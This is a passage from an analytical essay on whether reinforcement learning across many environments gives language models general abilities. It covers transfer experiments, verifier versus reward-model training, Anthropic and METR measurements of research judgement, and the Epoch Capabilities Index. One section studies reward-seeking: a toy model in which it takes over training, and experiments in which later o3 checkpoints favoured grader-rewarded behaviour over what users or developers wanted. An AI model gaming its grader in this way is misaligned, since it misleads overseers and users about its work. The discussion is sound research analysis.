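| None (imitation only) | 43.5 | 26.2 | 29.2 | 28.1 | 45.5 | 21.9 | 32.3 |
| Two | 52.2 | 46.4 | 47.7 | 53.1 | 57.6 | 46.9 | 49.2 |
| Four | 47.8 | 51.2 | 53.8 | 68.8 | 69.7 | 40.6 | 53.6 |
| Six | 58.7 | 61.9 | 50.8 | 65.6 | 63.6 | 43.8 | 55.2 |
| Eight | 54.3 | 52.4 | 56.9 | 68.8 | 69.7 | 40.6 | 53.9 |

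Cutting the training from eight domains to four made no real difference. Training on only two still produced nearly 80% of the overall gain, with scores rising by an average of 14.5 points in those two domains and 17.2 points in the other six.

This result is very different from that of Xi and colleagues' experiment, where agents improved little outside the environment they had trained in. The most likely reason is that all eight domains use the same terminal. A model that learns to inspect files, read error messages and stop repeating a failed command can use those habits in every domain without learning a new set of actions. By Xi and colleagues' definition, these tests are still held-in. Training in two domains also used only about 800 environments, so the small drop in the overall score could come from less practice as well as less variety.

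Yao and colleagues think imitation and pretraining supply skills, such as composing a search command, and that reinforcement learning mainly changes how the model chooses and combines them. They had GPT-5.4 record which of 60 skills appeared in each run on 589 tasks. Skills that tended to appear together before reinforcement learning still did so afterwards (correlation 0.83). But the similarities between tasks, judged by the skills the model used on them, changed a great deal (correlation 0.27).

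They also tried to predict which runs had succeeded. Given one solved run and one unsolved run, a classifier using only 12 features of the agent's behaviour scored the solved run higher 74% of the time. A classifier using the type of task and which skills appeared did so about 55% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected by chance. This agrees with Mehta and colleagues' behavioural account of their office-trained model, although knowing that an agent used a skill does not show whether it used the skill well.

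One of their experiments suggests that that model's increase in testing, from 37.5% to 73.3%, may explain less of its gain in programming than it appears to. Checking the work before finishing was one of the best predictors of success among the behaviours they examined, so they added a reward for it. The agent checked its work more often, but its benchmark scores were no better than with ordinary training. A penalty for repeating nearly the same command with nearly the same result did raise them. Agents that test more may succeed more often because they are better at the task in general.

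Variety seemed to matter more at the imitation stage. Yao and colleagues compared two sets of 13,600 example runs, one covering a narrow range of skills and the other a wide range. Models trained to imitate the two sets performed about equally well at first, but after the same reinforcement learning, the one trained on the wider set was well ahead. This is to be expected if reinforcement learning mostly combines skills that a model already has. It also fits the earlier finding that a model learned long chains of calculations only if it had already seen short ones.

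The quality of the graders mattered too. More than 60% of the environments in the original collection had at least one fault, such as a test that was too easy to satisfy. Training models of 2 to 27 billion parameters on fewer than 30% of the environments, after removing the faulty ones and those that GPT-5.4 could not solve, produced gains that were on average 106% larger on one terminal benchmark and 30% larger on another. A developer who keeps adding environments may therefore get more variety but worse training.

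### When code and search are not enough

Frontier developers rarely publish comparisons between narrow and broad training, but *DeepSeek-V3.2* contains one. After the imitation stage, DeepSeek trained its model with reinforcement learning only on the synthesised tasks described earlier, such as planning a trip under a budget. The model improved substantially on τ²-Bench and on two other tests of tool use, MCP-Universe and MCP-Mark. An experimental version whose reinforcement learning environments covered only code and search did not improve on these three tests.

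The synthesised tasks were far fewer than the search and coding tasks, but they came from many environments, each with its own tools. The comparison therefore supports the view that new environments matter more than additional tasks. DeepSeek also notes that reinforcement learning had not included the benchmarks' environments or tools.

However, the similarity between the synthesised tasks and the three benchmarks could explain the result just as well. In the synthesised tasks, the model calls unfamiliar tools to look up records and satisfy a list of constraints, which is close to what it does in the benchmarks. Fixing a bug is less similar. A fairer test would compare training on many environments with training on few, using practice tasks equally unlike the benchmarks in both cases.

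The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, mentioned earlier, reports almost the opposite result, with training on coding-agent tasks improving performance on other agentic tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. Xiaomi used more than 100,000 coding tasks, several times as many as DeepSeek lists. The models and tests also differed, so it is hard to tell whether quantity made up for a lack of variety or Xiaomi's model was better able to benefit from the training.

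### When subjects interfere

A broad mixture is also hard to balance. *Avalon-M1* (2026) lists 147 environments in eight economic sectors. Science and education make up 15% of the environments but about 85% of the 2.2 million tasks, while industry and infrastructure have four environments and 199 tasks. Picking tasks at random would hardly ever select one from industry and infrastructure. The training instead favours the environments the model is currently learning most from, and shifts to others as those gains level off.

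Progress in one subject can also undo progress in another, as may have happened when Hu and colleagues trained a small model on a mixture. According to *CARE-RL* (Zhang, Wu and Lu, 2026), training on all subjects together can change a model's weights in conflicting ways, while later subjects can damage what the model learned first if it is trained on them one after another.

To fix this, they record which way the weights moved during each stage of training. In later stages, they multiply any part of an update that points the same way as the earlier movement by 1.2, and any part that points the opposite way by 0.2. They leave the rest unchanged so the model can still learn something new. They trained two small models this way on instruction following, conversation and mathematics, with a more flexible grader for conversation. The models' average scores were 1.0 and 0.9 points above those of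 the best competing method.

This improvement is modest, perhaps because the method removes only part of the interference or because there was little to remove at this scale. Xi and colleagues' agents also forgot little when they moved from one environment to the next.

Imitation appears to cause more interference than practice does. *Learning What vs. Learning How* (2026) trained agents through different harnesses, the software connecting a model to its environment. Imitation with a single harness made the agents worse at using others, but practising with GRPO on a single harness did not. In several cases, practising with one harness also helped with harnesses that the agent had met only during imitation. Shared habits would explain this better than separate skills for each harness. The result also fits the earlier evidence that practice changes a model less than imitation does.

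### How training selects habits

Why would office practice make a model test its code more often, when nobody rewarded it for testing? Biologists have a useful tool for such questions, the Price equation, which relates the change in a trait to how strongly the trait goes along with reproductive success. In reinforcement learning, the advantage *A* plays the part of reproductive success. If *z* is 1 when an attempt shows a trait and 0 when it does not, then for a small update the average changes roughly in proportion to the covariance of the two:

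$$\Delta \bar z \propto \text{Cov}(A, z)$$

In the earlier group of eight attempts, each of the two successes had an advantage of +1.73 and each of the six failures had −0.58. If the model ran a test in four attempts, including both successes, the average advantage would be about +0.58 for attempts with a test and −0.58 for those without, so training would make testing more common. This would happen even if testing had not contributed to the successes.

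*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a very simple simulated model. The reward depended only on the quality of an action, but a second trait was correlated with quality. Training made that trait more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. If no attempt showed the trait, training could not change it.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) develops a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring the pressures that make traits spread during training. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. The paper is from Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

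Suppose, for example, that a developer can run only 1,000 attempts. If they are split evenly among ten environments, a trick that works in only one environment can help in 100 attempts, but if they are split among 1,000 environments, it can help in only one. A habit that works everywhere can help in all 1,000 attempts in either case, provided that what the model learns about it in one environment carries over to the next.

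This is more or less the mechanism the developers are relying on. It would explain why training on thousands of environments could produce careful, persistent agents, while training on one produces a specialist. It also suggests that a developer could train more general habits into an agent without spending more on computing, although the extra environments cost money to build.

Besides useful habits, a model could learn a more troubling strategy, which is to think about how its work will be graded and then do whatever would score well. Researchers call this reward-seeking. It helps in almost every training environment, because every environment has a grader.

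*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, explores this with a toy mathematical model. In each attempt, the AI either reasons about the reward or relies on skills specific to the environment. Both approaches improve with use, and some of the improvement carries over to similar environments. In the simulations, reward-seeking could take over even if it was very rare at first, as long as training included enough different environments. It needed a wider variety of environments when it started out rarer.

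That result depends on the assumptions that thinking about the reward helps the model on average and that reward-seeking transfers between environments at least as well as the specific skills do. The essay describes several of its own simplifications as unrealistic. A reader pointed out in the comments that arithmetic also works across environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The argument therefore implies that variety will favour general strategies, but not which ones.

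The experimental evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of its reinforcement learning and taught each one that its grader would reward one behaviour while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose the behaviour the grader would reward. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an openly documented model, and did not find the effect. Neither experiment compared varied training with narrow training, so the prediction about variety is still untested.

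The behaviour of Surge's office-trained model fits both accounts. It might run more tests because it has learned that good work needs checking, or because it expects someone to grade the result. Both explanations predict the same behaviour as long as the grader can detect every mistake that matters, but they could predict very different behaviour on work that no program can check.

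## From checkable answers to open-ended work

Much valuable work has no answer that a program can check. Somebody has to judge a strategy memo, advice or a plan for the next experiment, and competent judges may disagree. Nearly all the tests in the experiments so far had checkable answers, so they provide little evidence about such work. Amodei claimed that Anthropic already sees substantial generalisation to unverifiable tasks, but gave no figures. Better evidence has appeared since, including a small controlled experiment from the University of California, Riverside, and internal measurements from Anthropic.

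### Separating the prompts from the reward

Developers usually train models on mathematics with a verifier, which compares the final answer with a reference answer, and on conversation with a reward model, which scores the whole response. If the two kinds of training have different effects, the cause could be the prompts or the reward. *Where and What to Reward?* varies the prompts and the reward separately.

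Each run started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, and made 15 passes through 5,000 prompts. Some runs used competition mathematics. Others used "web" questions from many subjects, mostly scientific, which also have reference answers. The rest used either a mixture or ordinary chat requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. Only 4.4% of the chat requests were about mathematics or statistics. The reward model scored responses without a reference answer, even in mathematics. Chat requests have no reference answers, so the researchers could not use a verifier with them.

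| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | AIME | HumanEval (code) | MBPP (code) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | Arena-Hard (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 44.1 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 61.1 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web questions | verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 62.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics | reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 57.6 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
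| Web questions | reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 56.1 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 56.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 56.4 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The last two columns are scores on open-ended tests. A language model compares each of the trained model's answers with one from an older version of GPT-4, and the score is roughly the percentage of comparisons the trained model wins.

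Scores in mathematics and programming hardly depended on the kind of training. Chat training raised MATH-500 by 7.6 points, and mathematics training with a verifier raised it by 8.2. The verifier run scored 2.6 points higher on AIME, but that lead may be mostly noise, since two runs of the half-and-half mixture that differed only in random seed were 1.5 points apart on the same test. The verifier's advantage on MBPP is more consistent.

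The chat scores varied far more. Replacing the verifier with the reward model added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval when the prompts were mathematics problems, and 12.7 when they were web questions. Correct answers to a competition problem differ little in quality. With the reward model, the score rose steadily from 34.3 to 61.2 as the prompts became more open-ended.

Training on more checkable questions did not close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers had trained with a verifier on about 230,000 web questions, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval and 65.0 on Arena-Hard, about the same as the models trained with a verifier on 5,000 questions. This weakens the case that a large enough variety of checkable questions will eventually produce good open-ended answers, although the training used single questions rather than the agentic environments that developers now favour.

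### Trouble for the simple story

Two results do not fit the simplest account of how checkable tasks could produce general ability, which is that practising them improves a model's reasoning, and better reasoning then improves everything else. A model that practised chat requests gained almost as much in mathematics as one that practised checkable tasks, though on this account it should have gained much less. One model also won twice as many AlpacaEval comparisons as another with nearly equal scores in mathematics and programming, though the two should have been about equally good at conversation.

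As in the experiments on single subjects, a likelier explanation for the shared gains is that almost any reinforcement learning makes a pretrained model answer properly. Training on about 1,000 chat requests for 15 steps can't have taught the model much programming, yet it raised its HumanEval score from 58.5% to 83.5%. When the researchers repeated part of the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, repairing badly written line breaks in the *untrained* model's code raised its MBPP score from 9.8% to 43.1%.

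The researchers think that reasoning improved. They sorted the wrong answers on MATH-500 and found that reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of all problems to about 20%, while formatting errors were rare throughout. However, they counted answers that degenerated into endless repetition as reasoning errors, so some of the improvement may come from less repetition. On AIME, the trained models also stayed ahead of the base model when each had up to 32 attempts per problem. This fits better with a real gain in reasoning, though Yue and colleagues often found that base models caught up only after more than 32 attempts.

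The same doubt applies to the apparently large transfer from mathematics to conversation. Mathematics practice with a verifier raised the Arena-Hard score from 26.5 to 64.2, a gain 71% as large as the one from chat practice. But the base model had run into the length limit on about a quarter of the Arena-Hard prompts, and after mathematics practice this happened on only 3%. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to finish an answer, which is a useful but one-time improvement.

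A further run started with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions. Training on mathematics with a verifier raised its Arena-Hard score only from 26.0 to 27.2, and training on web questions lowered it to 25.0. Training on chat with the reward model raised it to 45.9. Llama is also smaller than the earlier model and from another family, so the runs differ in more than their starting point. But the most relevant similarity to frontier models is that they, too, answer properly before training on checkable tasks begins.

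The experiment shows that much of the early gain in mathematics and programming doesn't require checkable tasks. Correctness may still matter. People usually prefer a sound solution to a faulty one, so a reward model trained on their preferences may reward good reasoning without a reference answer.

Verifier practice can also undo some of the benefit of chat practice. When a chat-trained model then practised mathematics with a verifier, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2, although its Arena-Hard score stayed about the same. When the order was reversed, the model reached 83.2% on MATH-500, the best result of any 4-billion-parameter run, and 80.3 on Arena-Hard, but only 48.8 on AlpacaEval. A developer who wants both abilities has to train for both, and can then get most of each.

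### Judges, length and scale

Qwen2-72B-Instruct judged all of these answers, with no human raters. When the researchers replaced it with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the chat-trained model's lead over the mathematics-trained one shrank from 31 points to 13 on AlpacaEval and from 15 to 8 on Arena-Hard. The models stayed in the same order, so the asymmetry is probably real, but its size depends a lot on the judge. The reward model and the judges may also have biases in common that people do not share. The chat-trained model wrote longer answers, but this explains little of its lead, which fell only from 15.2 points to 14.2 on Arena-Hard after adjusting for length and formatting.

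The runs were also short. Each took about three hours on eight graphics processors and made 60 rounds of updates, compared with 10,400 steps for R1-Zero. The models answered in a single turn without extended reasoning. On the AIME exams of 2024 to 2026, the best run in the table reached 14.3%, whereas R1-Zero reached 77.9% on the 2024 exam. The experiment therefore covers the early part of training, when almost any reward helps. With much longer training, the verifier runs might score well above the others in mathematics, and reasoning at that level might improve open-ended work in ways that 60 rounds of updates cannot.

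Conversation is also a fairly easy kind of open-ended work. Choosing the next experiment is harder because it requires judgement about a problem that may take weeks to solve, and a pleasant, well-organised answer can still be the wrong choice.

### Anthropic's measurements of research work

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that AI is already speeding up AI development. It reports rapid progress on checkable work, such as making the training code of a small AI model run faster. The average speed-up Anthropic's models achieved on this task rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

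Citing several kinds of evidence, the essay also claims that less tangible abilities, such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks, have "so far followed the same curve". If this is right, judgement has at least improved along with performance on checkable tasks.

In May 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had a 76% success rate on the most open-ended tasks in employees' everyday work, up 50 percentage points in six months. Claude rated the sessions, counting one as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. Anthropic warns that changes in what people ask for can shift the rate in the short term.

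Here, however, "open-ended" describes problems with no clear specification, where the engineer does not know in advance what the answer will look like. In Anthropic's example, a routine upgrade had started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the debugging flag responsible in about two hours. This was hard and useful work, but anyone could check the result by seeing whether the crashes stopped. The success rate is good evidence that models can handle vague instructions, but much weaker evidence about tasks whose results are a matter of opinion.

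The same limitation applies to an experiment in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety: how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed and tested their own ideas and closed 97% of the gap between a minimum and a maximum score, whereas two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

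Anthropic relies on its staff to judge code quality. Many of them believe Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and is now about as good, though not all agree. These are at least human judgments of something no test suite fully measures.

### Choosing the next step

The closest thing to a direct test of research judgement uses records of real work. Anthropic took sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a model scored poorly on a benchmark. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had set off in an unhelpful direction, gave various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked them to suggest a next step. Another Claude model, which was also shown how the session ended, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

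Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. The difference is about 17 of the 129 moments. If the moments were a random sample and the two results were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 6 points, so luck alone is unlikely to explain it.

Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison with people is much less fair than the comparison between models. It chose these moments because the researcher's decision had gone badly. The judge had evidence of that, but no results for the model's suggestion, because nobody had tried it. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

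Those two rates give a rough sense of how a model would compare over a whole project. If a share *q* of the decisions are of the kind that people get wrong, the model would make the better suggestion at a rate of

$$0.64\,q + 0.20\,(1-q)$$

This exceeds one half only when *q* is above about 68%. Researchers would therefore still have the better judgement overall unless they were wrong in over two thirds of their decisions.

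Because all the models were tested on the same moments, the improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number. But Claude judged Claude's suggestions, so newer models might be getting better at research, or better at writing suggestions that a related model rates highly. Human graders, like those in Epoch AI's test of research work, would help to separate these explanations. Anthropic says that large gaps remain in Claude's ability to choose goals, and that it is unclear whether today's training methods can close them.

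### Ord's objection

Toby Ord replied in June that transfer to non-verifiable tasks is notably smaller, and that progress on them may level off at a lower point. His view is partly compatible with Anthropic's account, since judgement could be improving quickly, as Anthropic reports, while remaining well behind programming, as Ord expects. They disagree more sharply about where the improvement will end, which is hard to settle from the trend so far.

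Suppose that a model's success rate on some kind of task follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling *L*:

$$y = \frac{L}{1+e^{-t}}$$

With a ceiling of 95%, the success rate rises from 4.5% at *t* = −3 to 11.3% at *t* = −2. With a ceiling of 60%, it rises from 2.8% to 7.2%. Both rates grow about two and a half times, so they appear to be on the same curve, but by *t* = 3 the first is above 90% and the second has levelled off at about 57%. Anthropic's observation that it has not yet seen progress slow is therefore compatible with Ord's prediction, at least for abilities still at an early stage.

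There is a little evidence that progress has accelerated more on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended work. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers have deliberately pushed for improvement and can check answers automatically. It cautions that progress on harder-to-verify tasks may not have accelerated in the same way. It did not measure those tasks, so this is a gap in the evidence for general acceleration more than a finding against it.

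### METR's hard-to-score tasks

METR, which does not sell models, tested public models on both checkable and open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports results on tasks relevant to AI research and development. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's original chart showed the time horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Anthropic notes that METR had already put Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours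 or more.

Models were weaker on tasks that call for judgement than on coding. Newsroom America describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models that could finish long programming jobs could not design one evaluation that specialists wanted. This supports the first part of Ord's claim quite strongly. It also suggests that Anthropic's success rates are a poor guide to judgement, since METR's staff assessed the designs directly and the task had no crash to fix or score to raise.

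Both results show the level that models have reached, but not how fast their judgement is improving. METR considered none of the designs useful, for example, which would still be true if they had gone from hopeless to nearly useful in a year. The results are therefore compatible with Anthropic's claim that less tangible abilities have followed the same curve as programming, but don't confirm it. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, whom Newsroom America quotes, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them, but said that a fuller understanding would need much more work.

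Designing a useful evaluation may also be harder than most programming. Some of the gap would then reflect the difficulty of the task rather than whether a program can check the result. The philosophy task is more helpful here because people also did it, and did it better.

Ord's prediction of a lower ceiling remains untested, because a ceiling only becomes visible once progress slows. Even steady improvement on METR's hard-to-score tasks would not show that training on checkable tasks was responsible. Developers often combine verifiers with reward models, and in the Riverside experiment, training with the reward model on open-ended prompts improved open-ended answers most. To find out how much the checkable tasks contribute, a developer would have to train a frontier model with and without them and have people judge the work of both versions.

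## How the Epoch Capabilities Index finds one general factor

Researchers outside the leading companies cannot retrain a frontier model with the checkable tasks left out, but they can compare the scores of many models on many benchmarks. These scores are consistent enough across benchmarks that Epoch AI can summarise most of a model's results in one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). If practice improved only the practised skills, some models might instead be strong in mathematics, others in programming and others in general knowledge. A single general ability would explain the consistency, but so would several other things.

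### One equation for every score

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index. They give each model *m* an ability $C_m$, and each benchmark *b* a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The S-shaped function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 0.1, a model of ability 150 should score σ(1), or about 73%, on a benchmark of difficulty 140, and σ(−1), or about 27%, on one of difficulty 160.

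The equation comes from item response theory, which educational researchers use to compare students who sat different exams. These researchers normally apply it to single questions, but Ho and colleagues apply it to a benchmark's average score because many benchmarks have no published results for each question.

The slope determines how quickly scores rise with ability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model needs about 35 more points of ability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A steep benchmark therefore separates models of nearly equal ability well when their ability is close to its difficulty, but it can barely distinguish between models far above that level, which all score near 100%, or between models far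 below it, which all score near zero.

### Comparing models that took different tests

Ho and colleagues started from a table of 179 models and 38 benchmarks. It contains only 1,324 scores, so about four fifths of it is empty, and many pairs of models share few or no benchmarks.

The method links models that have taken different benchmarks by using the benchmarks they share with other models. Suppose every slope is 0.1 and model A scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one. Its ability is then 10 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the hard one's, so the two benchmarks are 20 points apart. Model B has taken only the hard benchmark and scored 50%, which puts it 10 points above model A. The equation also predicts that model B would score 88% on the easy benchmark. In practice, a computer estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes at once by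 searching for the values that best reproduce the known scores.

Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. If Epoch added 10 to every ability and every difficulty, or doubled them all and halved the slopes, the predicted scores would stay the same. Epoch therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These values are arbitrary, so the 15% difference between them doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable in any useful sense.

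The current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It gives each model a single estimate and a range of plausible values, and includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. The calculation doesn't use release dates, company names or computing power, so the steady rise in the index over time isn't built into the method.

The method assumes a single ability. Its equation includes only one, so it would produce one number per model even if models had ten unrelated abilities. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe a model. The evidence for a general factor is how well that number reproduces the model's scores.

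### How well one number fits

The predictions match the benchmark scores quite well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Ho and colleagues also compared the models' estimated abilities with METR's time horizons, which were not among the 38 benchmarks. The abilities accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks.

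Epoch AI calculated the rank correlation between every pair of 15 benchmarks. This is 1 if two benchmarks put models in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (One passage on Epoch's page swaps these two figures, but Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* confirms the order given here.) A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank in programming nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

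Principal component analysis summarises a table of scores in a similar way. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then repeats this for the variation that remains. When Burnham did this for Epoch AI, the first component captured about half the variance. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath to 0.30 for the science test GPQA Diamond, so the component is close to a plain average.

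The correlations and the first component are two descriptions of the same pattern, so they should not count as separate pieces of evidence. If every pair among *K* benchmarks had the same correlation *r*, the first component's share of the variance would be

$$r + \frac{1-r}{K}$$

If every pair of benchmarks had a correlation of 0.5, the general factor would explain 51% of the variance with 40 benchmarks and 60% with five. Using fewer benchmarks therefore produces a somewhat larger general factor even for the same models. Burnham also had to fill gaps in the table of scores with estimates from similar models, which probably made the scores look more orderly than they are.

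Other researchers have also found a large first factor, but its size varies. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two earlier studies. Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that explains 65.6% of the variance, while Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the scores of 29 models.

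Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) ran the most demanding test in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, predicting scores they had hidden. They collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two numbers per model were enough to describe most of the scores. For each of 27 models, they then used five of its own scores and data from before its release to predict its remaining scores. The typical error was 4.83 points, which is small compared with the progress models make in a year or two, but it can easily exceed the difference between rival models. Predictions based on two numbers were better than those based on one.

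### "Claudiness"

Burnham's second component was only borderline statistically significant, but easy to interpret. It had large positive weights on four tests in which a model acts as an agent: The Agent Company (0.42), OSUniverse (0.37), OSWorld (0.35) and the Factorio Learning Environment (0.33). It had large negative weights on two visual tests, VideoMME (−0.35) and VPCT (−0.28), and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). A model scored high on this component if it was better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than its general level would suggest.

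A colleague of Burnham's recognised the description as Claude, Anthropic's model. The five models highest on the component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Burnham called the component "Claudiness". GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini were both among the lowest five, which shows that the component describes a model's pattern of strengths and weaknesses and has little to do with its overall capability.

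Ho and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their errors when they predicted benchmark scores from one number per model. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Both analyses use much the same data, so their agreement adds little evidence.

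Burnham takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, where each ability needs its own work. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. The weakness in vision is less informative, since a model may receive poor information from the part that processes images and still reason well about it. The second component is also small compared with the first. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) scores each model on four abilities. This predicts left-out scores better than using one ability, but it needs extra assumptions because the data are so sparse.

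### Why correlation does not show a single ability

Suppose a company has one team working on mathematics and another on programming, and neither team's work helps the other. Its next four models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 in mathematics and 25, 45, 55 and 85 in programming. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.98. Both rose because the company kept funding both teams, without any skill transferring between the subjects.

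The overall correlation can be strongly positive even when the two abilities compete for the same budget. In the next example, four companies each release one model per year. They have equal budgets but divide them differently between mathematics and programming.

| Year | Mathematics scores | Programming scores |
|---|---|---|
| First | 15, 20, 25, 30 | 30, 25, 20, 15 |
| Second | 45, 50, 55, 60 | 60, 55, 50, 45 |
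| Third | 75, 80, 85, 90 | 90, 85, 80, 75 |

Within each year, models that are better at mathematics are worse at programming, with a rank correlation of −1. Across all 12 models, the correlation is +0.79, which happens to equal Epoch's median for benchmarks in the same category. The first principal component would explain 95% of the variance, but it would be wrong to call it general ability.

Psychologists have argued about the same problem for over a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single ability, *g*, was responsible. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes between *g* as a statistical regularity, the first component of a set of test scores, and *g* as something in the mind that causes that regularity. Researchers can accept the regularity and still doubt that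 it has a single cause.

One of the doubters, Thomson, argued in 1916 that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of many small abilities. If there were 1,000 independent abilities that all counted equally, and each benchmark drew on a random 700 of them, two benchmarks would share about 490 abilities. Their correlation would be about 490/700, or 0.7, which is close to what Epoch found, even though this example includes no general ability.

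Thomson's account resembles the in-between possibility, in which practice teaches habits such as rereading the instructions and checking the result. Scores on benchmarks where these habits help would correlate, and a model that acquired the habits would improve on all of those benchmarks. It would still gain little on a test that depended on something else.

Benchmark correlations are therefore good evidence that models are not completely unrelated specialists, like AlphaGo and a translation program, but weak evidence about what would happen if a developer trained a model on only one kind of task. To find that out, researchers have to change the training and observe the effect, as they did in the experiments on single subjects and single environments.

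### Release dates and computing power

Epoch acknowledges that its correlations depend heavily on the range of release dates. Mixing old and new models makes a general factor look stronger than it is. METR's time-horizon data run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank the newer model higher. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, a period short enough that benchmarks can rank some of them differently.

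To reduce the effect of release date, Krakauer compared only models of about the same age, using four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among seven models from the following six months, and 64% among four models released after that, when reasoning models arrived.

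Specialised reinforcement learning might produce a fall of that kind, but four models are far too few to establish it. Scores from four models can have at most three components, so even meaningless data would give a large first component. By then, leading models were also close to full marks on some of these tests, so the remaining differences between their scores are mostly noise. Krakauer treats the result as provisional. A larger study of models released within the same few months would be more useful than another table covering six years.

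Epoch mentions computing power alongside release date as something that raises all scores together, but the two have different implications for general ability. A release date reflects everything that companies had done by then, including separate work on each skill, while computing power in pretraining is much closer to a single input. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) found that one component explained nearly 80% of the variation between models, and that within a family of models it rose linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. If pretraining a larger model on similar text improves nearly every score, that looks a lot like the deep world.

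The argument is weaker for recent models because developers now spend part of their computing power on reinforcement learning with tasks they choose. A model that used more computing power may simply have been trained on more of the tested skills.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Models can also differ in how well their training prepared them for a particular test. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) removed much of this difference by training all 61 models on a benchmark's own practice questions before testing them on it. They did this separately for each of 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 trained models.

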